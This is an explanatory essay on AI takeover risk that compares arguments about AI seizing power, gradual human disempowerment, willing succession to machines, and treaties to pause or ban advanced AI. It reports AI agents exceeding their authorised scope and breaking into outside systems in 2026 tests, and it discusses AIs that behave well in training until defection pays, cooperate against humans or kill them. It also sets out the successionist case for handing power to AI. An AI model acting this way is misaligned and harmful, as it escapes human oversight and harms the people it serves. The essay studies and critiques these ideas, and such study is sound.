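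The example of Go supports the first of these claims better than the last. Go has fixed rules, and a program can practise against itself at great speed, but an AI has no comparable way to practise seizing a planet.

Soares expects human resistance to fail because he thinks the main obstacle to an overwhelming advantage is the quality of thinking, not the supply of equipment. Living cells already build complex molecular machinery, so a mind that understood proteins well enough might design microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. It could hire people over the internet for the physical work. A hostile or indifferent AI could use any destructive plan that worked, but people trying to protect the world would have to stop every other dangerous AI while leaving the world intact.

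He also expects the danger to arrive suddenly, because a design for such a machine that is 90% complete does not have 90% of the effect, and a million hours of work by six-year-olds cannot replace a hundred thousand hours by trained engineers. Carlsmith found the first comparison less convincing than the second, pointing out that the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and needed years of improvement before they could cross the Atlantic.

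### Rivals, training and physical limits

The computer scientist Yann LeCun doubts that any AI could get far enough ahead to take over. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his reasoning from an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. LeCun argues that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so no one keeps a decisive lead. He also argues that if an AI tried to manipulate people, their own AI assistants would block it, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Takahashi's point about prediction supports LeCun's view, since an AI would need vastly more computing power than its rivals to predict their actions.

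Competition among AIs is a better safeguard against a single power-seeking AI than against many. Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns the combined effect of all the systems that seek power, and he notes that AIs with quite different objectives might cooperate against humans. Competition protects people only if some of the most powerful AIs reliably support them.

Another reply is that training may shape an AI's goals well enough. Developers only need a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, not in every conceivable one. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that strong selection against visible power-seeking during training "goes a long way". He also gives limited weight to a popular comparison with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Developers, unlike evolution, can watch for such results and try to prevent them.

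Developers can only select against behaviour they can see. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a system's awareness of whether it is in training or deployment among the preconditions for the danger. A system that could tell the difference, and had long-term goals, might behave well until it had more to gain by behaving badly. Good behaviour in tests is therefore real but incomplete evidence of safety. How incomplete it is depends on whether training tends to produce such goals, and nobody has shown convincingly that it must or that it can't.

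Physical bottlenecks could slow an AI that tried to seize power. Carlsmith notes that chip factories cost billions of dollars and that some research needs laboratories, workers and experiments, which are hard to hide. A system that took enormous resources to train might need still more to improve itself. These limits give people time to respond, but they weaken as factories, laboratories and weapons are automated. They also do little to stop an AI that gains influence by selling things people want.

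### Warning shots

People also disagree about whether humanity would use that time. A warning shot is a failure serious enough to alert people but not to wipe them out. Soares expects few large ones, because he thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be nearly able to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, as he believes they did with the coronavirus pandemic, which did not lead to a worldwide ban on risky virus research.

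Carlsmith is more hopeful. He notes that accidents much smaller than the pandemic led the United States and other countries to cut back on nuclear power, and that people have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. He thinks that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, the response might include research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. Both sets of examples are relevant, but AI looks more like the hard cases because so many companies and governments profit from it.

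Koçak and colleagues found a similar division when they compared LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The two agree about the current state of the technology and both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people can recover from failures.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope during tests and broken into other organisations' computer systems. The incidents show that current AI can harm outsiders even before wider deployment. They are better evidence that developers have trouble controlling capable agents than that such agents could defeat everyone else. They don't show that any of these systems was seeking lasting power, or could have kept it once people responded,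 and the damage was far below Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold.

### Takeover without extinction

Carlsmith's 5% estimate covers permanent human disempowerment, which people could survive, rather than only extinction. He put the chance that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 95%, because he thought it would very likely destroy most of the future's potential value, whether or not anyone remained alive.

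A failure-mode analysis from October 2026 separates outcomes that people often run together. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three ways in which AI could permanently ruin humanity's prospects:

- Extinction means that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain.
- Irreversible collapse means that civilisation has lost, for good, the capacity it needs for a viable human future, although people may still be alive.
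- Permanent disempowerment means that humans have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and have no realistic way to regain it, even if they are numerous and well off.

Extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment can overlap, but neither collapse nor disempowerment has to involve extinction. A rich population under a machine government that it could never remove would be disempowered without any collapse. Anyone who argues that a takeover would cause extinction has to explain much more than the fall of governments, because people live in many places and some depend little on modern infrastructure. Anyone who argues that collapse or disempowerment would be permanent has to explain why later generations could not recover. A takeover that people reversed after fifty years might be terrible, but it would not in itself count as any of the three outcomes.

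Sienicki and Sienicki also show how to keep the probabilities apart. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and let Q be the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if C happens. The total risk is then

P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(one of the outcomes occurs without C).

They do not estimate any of these quantities. As an illustration, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 30% chance that at least one of the three outcomes follows would contribute 3%. If the second term were 2%, the total would be 5%. The second term covers gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step. It would also cover a bloodless takeover that caused no disaster, and someone looking only for catastrophes would miss both.

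### Whether a ruling AI would kill, keep or ignore humans

An AI that had taken control could kill people without hating them. Carlsmith points out that killing could serve its aims if humans still threatened its plans or competed with it for resources. The post *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that survivors might build other AIs that could become rivals.

An AI that seized control might also have reasons to keep people alive. It might need human workers for a while, as Butler expected of his machines, although better robots would remove that reason. It might also care slightly about humans. If it could expand through space, Earth would be a tiny share of its resources, so even a weak preference for our survival might be enough for it to spare us.

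The last argument is not secure, because sparing Earth could mean giving up a great deal in absolute terms, for instance if it delayed expansion and put distant stars out of reach. An AI that valued each additional star as much as the first might not give up that much for something it cared about only slightly. The argument works if the AI gets less and less value from additional resources, or if it wants some variety in how it uses them.

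In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) expects a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, to kill a large fraction of humanity, but he considers extinction unlikely. He calls the notes speculative. One reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* put the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover nearer 50% than 99%. These views, like MIRI's expectation of extinction, are personal judgements about minds that nobody has built.

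Greenblatt adds that moderate disagreements about the death toll, such as whether to expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%, should not change what people do now. That is reasonable advice for anyone deciding whether to prevent a takeover. The difference matters more for the long-run path of a civilisation, because survivors might one day regain some influence.

An AI might also ignore humans, as Bess's android Tóngzhì more or less does. This would be safe only if the AI's projects did not disturb the things people need. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a world in which robots become the main producers, consumers and voters. Solar panels earn landowners more than crops do, and pollution that does not harm machines builds up. The robots kill some violent protesters, but most people die of starvation or other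 side effects of an economy that no longer depends much on them.

### Who intends the killing

Critch and Tsimerman classify this story as unintentional, because nobody in it has the goal of killing humanity. Unintentional killing is the first of their five classes of event in which all or almost all humans die. In the other four, the intent to kill comes from states, institutions, individuals or AI itself. A case that fits several classes goes into the first of them.

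In the example for states, governments program fleets of drones to attack whenever a rival crosses a fixed line. Each automatic response triggers a larger one, and leaders who try to stop the process look weak. In the example for institutions, robotics companies become independent enough to fight their own governments, and one of them releases a deadly pathogen after vaccinating its staff. In the example for individuals, people practise atrocities in simulated worlds until some want to commit one in reality. These stories show how such an event could happen, but give little indication of how likely it is.

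A case belongs in one of the last four classes if there was intent to kill some people, even if the wider deaths were an accident. The drone war therefore counts as intentional, although no government wanted to destroy humanity. It is also not a takeover in the usual sense, because the machines are carrying out policies that humans gave them.

The taxonomy covers the deaths of "almost all" humans as well as all humans, so some of its cases would not count as extinction under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling births because it would not involve killing anyone.

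## Gradual displacement and willing handover to machines

Machines could come to rule without a takeover. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as institutions stop depending on human work and consent, even if no AI tries to gain power. In a succession, people deliberately hand power to machines because they think machines deserve it.

### Economy, culture and state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that large institutions serve people partly because those institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, cultures need people to pass them on, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI could fill all these roles, institutions might gradually stop serving human interests while keeping their names and official purposes.

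In the economy, most people get their income and bargaining power from work. Woodhouse, in *The Slow Way*, an article based on interviews with two of the paper's co-authors, points out that masters had to keep even serfs and slaves alive because production depended on their labour. People whom machines can replace at every task don't have that protection. Consumer demand may not protect them either. Markets produce what buyers with money want, so if AI systems controlled most spending, factories would make more computer chips and fewer cheeseburgers.

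Culture has had a similar safeguard, because a way of life that left its followers dead or unable to work used to lose out to others. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly critical response to the paper, accepts that this limit would disappear once machines did the work. AI systems could then produce most of what people read and watch, as well as material for one another. David Duvenaud, another co-author, warned in an interview with Rob Wiblin that culture could become an independent replicator and drift in directions that harm humans.

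Governments need their citizens' money, labour and obedience. In *Position*, the version of their paper for the 2025 machine learning conference ICML, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent their citizens. AI could also give these states great influence over culture, which would make it harder for people to organise against them.

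When people lose influence over one system, their influence over others can weaken too. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes how companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. Favourable laws would help these companies replace more workers and gain more influence.

### From taxing wages to taxing machines

An imaginary country collects 100 units of revenue a year. Workers provide 80 of them through taxes on their wages and purchases, and company profits provide most of the rest. Over twenty years, companies automate most work. Revenue doubles to 200 units, of which 30 come from workers and 170 from taxes on machine output.

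At the start, a general strike would threaten 80% of the government's revenue. Twenty years later, it would threaten 15% and barely interrupt production. The government would have the money to treat its citizens much better, but less need to do so. If it had to choose between a university and a power station for data centres, it would probably collect more tax by choosing the power station. The companies that own the machines would by then provide 85% of the revenue, so ministers would take them seriously when they threatened to leave.

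The same companies run the AI systems that give citizens their news and help officials draft laws. Elections continue, but candidates who want heavier taxes on machines struggle to get attention, and eventually few stand.

Woodhouse compares this with the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil need little work from their citizens and give them few political rights. The comparison is useful, but oil wealth does not always have this effect. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and remains one. But it still needs most of its people to work, so its example doesn't show how a government would behave if it needed almost nobody's labour.

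Sienicki and Sienicki note that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence, but caution that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to disempowerment. The invented country's citizens could win back control if elections, protest or some other means still worked.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares Kulveit and colleagues' argument with three mechanisms that Bales proposed in 2024. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. The invented country fits disenfranchisement best, because nobody has to give its citizens orders.

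### Ownership

A common objection is that humans own the machines, so the machines' earnings belong to humans. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose their wages and still have economic power, because owners would live on their capital and have AI invest it for them. Even if AIs earned wages, competition might push their pay down to the cost of running the machines, and governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. Wiblin raised a similar objection with Duvenaud.

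*Also very rough response*, a reply to this critique, argues that the economy is hard to index. An index fund holds companies already on the stock market, but much of the new wealth might go to private companies or to ones that do not exist yet. Human owners' share of all wealth could also shrink if machines reinvested more of their earnings than people did. Most people own little capital, so ownership would not protect them unless governments redistributed the returns on capital.

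Ownership also depends on law. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) asks who would enforce laws protecting humans once humans had no leverage. The enforcer could be another AI, but then the protection would depend on whether that AI cared about humans. The enforcer could instead be a constraint inside the ruling AI, which is a form of alignment. This argument is strong against relying on property or voting rights to protect people indefinitely, but weaker against relying on them only until researchers have solved alignment.

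### Advisers

Truthful AI advisers could warn people that they were losing control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose power by accident. They could ask a superintelligent assistant where events were heading, and they would be few enough to make a deal with one another.

Defenders of the argument answer that competition could defeat even well-informed leaders. Suppose two teams of humans and AIs compete, and only the more powerful team survives. One team tells its AI to make it as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds that humans must stay in charge. The first team will probably win, and its humans may no longer be in charge.

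The result depends on how much power a side loses by keeping humans in charge and on whether the weaker side really is eliminated. Governments that can inspect one another's AI projects might agree to keep humans in charge, with each giving up a little power. Small companies competing for customers would find such an agreement much harder to reach.

An adviser can also gain power by being right. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. The system's answers affect how quickly this happens, so a pre-release test of whether any single answer could do much harm would miss the long-term effect. For example, a minister who checks an AI's first hundred recommendations and finds them all sound might sign the next thousand without reading them, handing over those decisions without ever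 choosing to.

### Votes and resistance

Voters could act before they lose their influence. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, suggests that they could ban AI from critical sectors, or let AI-run companies grow only as they prove trustworthy. They could also require developers to train AIs in different ways, so that the AIs do not all end up with the same goals. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is pessimistic about such measures. It argues that if people cannot coordinate a pause in AI development, they will find it much harder to restrict AI's use, because using it gives companies and countries an advantage.

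Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens the problem but none that limits it. People organise and fight back when change threatens them, sometimes before it arrives. A rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause a political upheaval before the AI exists, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

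The objection makes a smooth decline look unlikely, but resistance could still fail. People can resist most effectively while they can still withhold something institutions need, so the invented country's citizens have a reason to act while they still provide 80% of the revenue.

### Whether the argument needs misaligned AI

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that the most convincing versions of the argument for gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI or leave power with a few humans. It offers a guess that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

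*Also very rough response* rejects this conclusion if "aligned" means roughly that an AI does what its developer wants and approves, but accepts it if the word means something much more ambitious, such as carrying out what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions. For example, an AI that faithfully served a company whose growth harms most people would be aligned only in the first sense.

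Defenders of the argument and its critic still disagree about institutions. The defenders think that chief executives and prime ministers already serve their organisations about as much as they direct them. If so, an AI loyal to an organisation might eventually sideline the organisation's leader. The critic expects leaders to notice this and insist on AIs that serve them personally.

The critic also doubts that AI would stay partly aligned for long, because developers would put millions of AIs to work on alignment. If those AIs were good enough to help, alignment would improve, and the improved AIs could help more. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be a takeover. A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* proposes another solution, corrigibility, which broadly means that an AI lets people correct it. Corrigibility might let people reverse bad decisions, but nobody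 has a detailed technical plan for achieving it.

Woodhouse reports the personal estimates of David Krueger, a co-author of the paper, who expects gradual disempowerment within five years and puts the chance of human extinction above 50%. The argument gives stronger support to the claim that most people could lose influence to a small elite than to the claim that every human could lose influence. If the elite kept control, humans would still rule, however badly most people fared.

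### How much work has moved by 2026

No published figure measures how much control people have lost to AI, but several measure how much work has moved to AI. The closest to a measure of decision-making comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. That figure covers one company that is unusually keen to use AI, and it doesn't measure who sets the goals or who can stop the work.

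Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. That figure doesn't measure who decides what the software should do. OpenAI stated in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its systems could do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

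Change is slower in the wider economy. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026). These figures don't measure how much of the firms' work AI does.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures do not measure how much authority the agents had.

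*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The gap does not prove that AI caused it, but it is a plausible early sign of lost bargaining power in an economy that still needs its workers.

### The case for succession

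Some delegation may be good for people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. On this view, AI would rule for the benefit of humans.

The journalist Sigal Samuel, quoted in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026), describes AI successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir. They object even to aligning AIs with human values, because they think AIs could become our moral superiors. They would hand the world over to AIs even if humans then went extinct.

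The case for a willing handover begins with the idea that whatever makes a mind valuable, such as understanding, joy or kindness, need not depend on its being made of cells. If machines had more of it than humans do, preferring humans might be mere loyalty to one's own species. Moravec's description of intelligent machines as humanity's progeny also appeals to family feeling, since most parents are pleased when their children surpass them, though children can normally succeed without their parents dying out.

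Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that people should prepare for succession but not fear it. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking succession to AI or AI-enhanced humans was inevitable: humanity has no unified view of how the world should be run, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

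The last step is the most doubtful, because the cleverest humans seldom rule, though a much larger gap in intelligence might matter more. In an interview with the editor of The Economist, covered in Semana's *Los humanos probablemente ya no estarán a cargo*, Elon Musk relied on the comparison with chimpanzees when he said humans were unlikely to still run the world in ten years. But even if Sutton and Musk are right about what will happen, it doesn't follow that anyone should welcome it or help bring it about.

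### Objections to succession

The machines that inherit the future might not be conscious, in which case nobody would be there to enjoy it, however impressive their science and art. There is no accepted test for consciousness in machines, so people could hand over to unconscious ones without knowing it, and if humans died out, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. A successionist who values conscious experience should therefore want to delay the handover until there is a reliable test.

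"Worthy" is also undefined. If intelligence were enough, an AI that was better than us at physics and wanted only to calculate digits of pi would be a worthy heir, but hardly anyone would be proud of it. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the writer Scott Alexander considers whether the heirs would be conscious, exist as individuals and care about art and philosophy. He admits that "a residual core of resistance" would bother him even if they met all these conditions, and he compares their arrival to an alien fleet heading for Earth. We would probably want to stop the aliens from taking our planet even if they wrote wonderful poetry. Creating a rival does not oblige anyone to surrender to it, so it would not be enough for a successionist to reply that we created the AIs and not the aliens.

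The ethics of extinction makes "worthy" even harder to define. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes three positions. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only insofar as the way it happens is bad, so a painless and voluntary end might be acceptable. On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because of what is lost afterwards, so someone could accept succession if the machines preserved what mattered. On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if humanity no longer existed. Two people could therefore both support a peaceful handover but disagree about whether the machines need to be worthy.

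People alive today have not agreed to any of this. Torres raises this objection in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), claiming that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want superintelligence to take over. The objection holds even if that claim is too strong, because most people have never been asked. Some supporters expect people to come round once they understand what AI could offer, but Torres doubts it. Even if people did come round, their agreement would mean little if they had formed their opinions on advice from the machines that stood to take over. Gradual disempowerment could in this way produce a handover that looked voluntary.

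*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers an explanation for the spread of the view that it would be good for AI to replace humanity. Adopting this view can ease the discomfort of people who help build AI while fearing what it may do, and old ideas about human cruelty or stupidity make it easier to accept. This plausibly explains why some people hold the view, but it does not show that the view is false.

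### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has little left to do. In a 2014 post quoted in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Musk had hoped that humans were not just a bootloader for digital superintelligence.

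The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the new post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI read it as a claim that humans were building a successor species. That is a natural reading, but Musk did not say in the post that humans should disappear, and he still had concerns about AI safety, as reported in International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026).

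That week Alexander published an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that superintelligence would want to kill everyone. Alexander wanted scientists to have time to solve alignment, but warned that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would leave civilisation in "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". One reader accused him and others in AI safety of preferring human disempowerment to continued human progress. The letter linked to Plan A, part of a scenario called *AI 2040*. As Torres describes it, people in the scenario willingly give all power to trustworthy AIs, which then build a utopia for them. Humans could live on under the AIs' rule.

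Torres argues that the focus on successionists hides a larger group: the many people in Silicon Valley who reject replacement by machines built from scratch, but hope that humans will become posthuman by enhancing themselves or uploading their minds. Torres counts them as pro-extinctionist too if they want these posthumans to replace our biological species. Others in the group want posthumans and ordinary humans to live side by side, which Torres calls the "coexistence view". Torres thinks this is unrealistic because posthumans would have no reason to keep ordinary humans who used up valuable resources.

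Torres is right that opposing AI succession does not commit anyone to keeping biological humans. The evidence about what particular people want is weaker. Torres cites Sam Altman's view that humans must merge with machines to survive, but The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes him in May 2026 as wanting tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them. Dario Amodei has written that uploads might help humanity transcend its physical limits but also carry risks, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never publicly call for our species to die out. Torres also argues that posthumans would discard ordinary humans, but that is a prediction, and someone can hope for coexistence even if it would not last.

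## Refusing or abandoning AI

A civilisation could avoid takeover, gradual disempowerment and succession by not building machines that could rule it. In Butler's novel Erewhon, the people do this by destroying their machinery. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. A refusal has to last, because a civilisation that builds such machines after fifty years faces much the same dangers.

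### Forms of refusal

A pause stops work for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. One company can pause by itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026, but a pause holds back the world's most advanced AI only if every developer near the front takes part. Inspectors must also be able to tell whether anyone is still doing large training runs, in which thousands of chips work for weeks to produce a new model.

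A cap lets development continue up to a limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti drafted with a colleague, would ban the development of AI systems above a set amount of computing power. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a milder treaty, in which systems above the threshold face strict oversight instead of a ban. Every country with enough chips to exceed the cap has to agree to it, and inspectors have to measure the computing used for each model. Capping ability directly would be harder because, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it.

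A permanent ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it, so future generations have to keep agreeing to it. Inspectors need to watch research as well as chips, because over centuries someone could find a way to build AI with fewer chips.

Giving up systems already in use requires the consent of everyone who depends on them, which might include hospitals, banks and armies. Inspectors would also have to find every copy of a model, which is harder than finding the steam engines banned in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, because a model is a file that anyone who has downloaded it can hide.

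A return to simpler technology, as in Tegmark's Reversion scenario, would require the most from people, since nearly everyone would have to agree to live without computers or be forced to. Inspectors would need to look for chip factories and power plants, but a society without modern communications might take years to notice that a distant region had started building them again.

### Better algorithms and the chance of a breach

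Inspectors can count chips, which are expensive and specialised, but they cannot count the ideas behind better algorithms, which achieve the same ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 243 (3⁵) in five years.

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Five years later, a developer could match a model trained at that limit with about 4 × 10²¹ operations. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about two years for a run at the limit and about three days for the later one.

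A ban would also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers would lose funding, colleagues and large machines to test their ideas on. Suppose the yearly gain dropped from threefold to 1.2-fold, a figure invented for illustration. The computing needed would then fall only 2.5-fold in five years, and a hundredfold reduction would take about 25 years instead of a little over four. But progress can come in jumps. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold. Another jump of that size could weaken a ban with little warning.

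A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds thinks superintelligence might take as few as 10²⁰ operations, or about 27 hours on one H100. If so, no government could enforce a limit on computing low enough to prevent it.

Let p be the chance that someone breaks the ban in any one year. If p stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the ban survives t years with probability

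(1 − p)^t.

If a ban on AI has a 1% chance of being breached each year, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a millennium. For a 90% chance of lasting a millennium, the yearly chance of a breach has to be about 0.01%.

If someone starts a secret AI project once a century on average, and inspectors stop 99 out of every 100, the yearly chance of a breach, meaning a project that succeeds, is 0.01%. A ban can therefore survive many attempts to break it if inspectors almost never fail.

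The assumption that p stays constant is doubtful. If p began at 1% and halved every fifty years as people got used to the ban, the ban would have about a 48% chance of lasting for ever. If more efficient algorithms made p rise instead, the ban would probably fail sooner than the formula implies. The value of p is also unknown, and putting an average into the formula can mislead. If p is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the ban has about a 45% chance of lasting a millennium, nearly all of it from the case where p is low. Using the average p of about 0.5% gives less than 1%.

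### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI sets out, in fifteen articles, what a government would have to agree to. Article I forbids the parties to build superintelligence or let anyone under their jurisdiction build it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI with enough cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector could not apply that definition to a half-finished project, so the treaty sets its working limits in numbers of computing operations.

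| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developers report the run in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

These limits would immediately prohibit training a model with as much computation as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the ban below that level partly to leave a margin for better algorithms, and they describe their numbers as guesses. People could keep running existing models, since developers have released many of them for anyone to download.

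Article III puts an Executive Council in charge. At first its only members are the United States and China, and it acts by consensus. A technical body under it counts chips, monitors training and can tighten the limits for thirty days in an emergency. Article IV sets the rules on training.

The next three articles deal with chips. Article V gives countries 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with the power of about 10,000 H100s, but that clusters below 100 might be quite difficult to find. Article VI tracks new chips from the factory onwards. This looks practical for now because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to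 make them. Article VII allows inspectors, cameras and sensors inside data centres. Owners must switch off any AI chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

Article VIII restricts research into more efficient training, better AI chips and ways of spreading training over many small sites, but allows work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Under Article IX, national agencies keep in touch with researchers in related fields and punish those who break the rules. Enforcement is easier because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, though millions of people have at least a basic technical knowledge of AI.

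Article X promises whistleblowers protection and asylum. It also allows up to twenty short-notice inspections a year in each country, and inspectors must get access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so as long as the United States and China are its only members, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. This makes the inspections weakest in the two countries where a secret project would be most likely to succeed, though each could still monitor the other with spies and satellites, and a veto would look suspicious.

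MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the remaining articles. Article XI gives a country five days to answer a complaint. Article XII allows sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, limited cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. Article XIII lets the technical body test new models in secret to update the limits. Article XIV covers amendments and a review every three years. Under Article XV, a country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, and the council may use that time to make sure the country does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

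A threat of attack might deter a small country from breaking the agreement, but attacking the United States or China for breaking it would risk war between nuclear powers. The agreement would therefore last only as long as both countries wanted it.

Countries that never signed are a smaller problem, at least at first. MIRI argues that a coalition could deter and detect their projects if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. That is plausible while few companies make the chips, but less so if chip manufacturing spreads or better algorithms let developers manage with older chips.

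Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for these restrictions. They propose starting with smaller measures, such as sharing information and giving notice of large training runs. They want the restrictions to last until researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years, which could take decades. Their plan is therefore a long pause, not a permanent ban, and it would not stop people from enhancing their own minds.

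### Technologies that people have given up

Many of the draft's clauses have precedents in arms treaties. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work for AI. Four other cases give some idea of when restraint lasts.

Japan is a favourite example of a country that gave up a weapon it already had. Portuguese traders brought firearms there in 1543, and within decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan then went back to the sword for more than two centuries. The historian David Howell disputes this in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009). Guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them against animals that damaged crops, and domains kept them in their armouries. Japan mostly stopped improving guns and using them in war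 after the Tokugawa shoguns had ended the civil wars and brought gunmaking under control.

The comparison with AI is fair in that guns gave armies a decisive advantage. But the shoguns faced no serious rival at home and no imminent foreign invasion, while governments competing over AI today have no such isolation. After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate and the domains hurried to buy and make modern weapons.

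Human reproductive cloning is a clearer example of restraint. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and a Chinese team announced in 2018 that it had cloned monkeys by a similar method, yet nobody has shown credible evidence of a cloned baby. Many countries ban the practice, though the United States has no federal ban and the 2005 United Nations declaration on human cloning is not binding. It is unclear how much the law contributes, since the method often fails and few people want a clone. A cloned child would also give a government or a company far less advantage than AI would. Even so, a related norm failed in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos.

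Joy's own precedent, the renunciation of biological weapons, appears weaker when examined closely. The 1972 convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people, and Russia did not admit the programme until 1992. People still argue about whether other countries held back because of the treaty or because germs are hard to aim and slow to work. When the United States gave up its biological weapons, it still had nuclear weapons. Giving up biological weapons therefore meant losing a much smaller advantage than giving up AI would, and the Soviet Union still broke the treaty.

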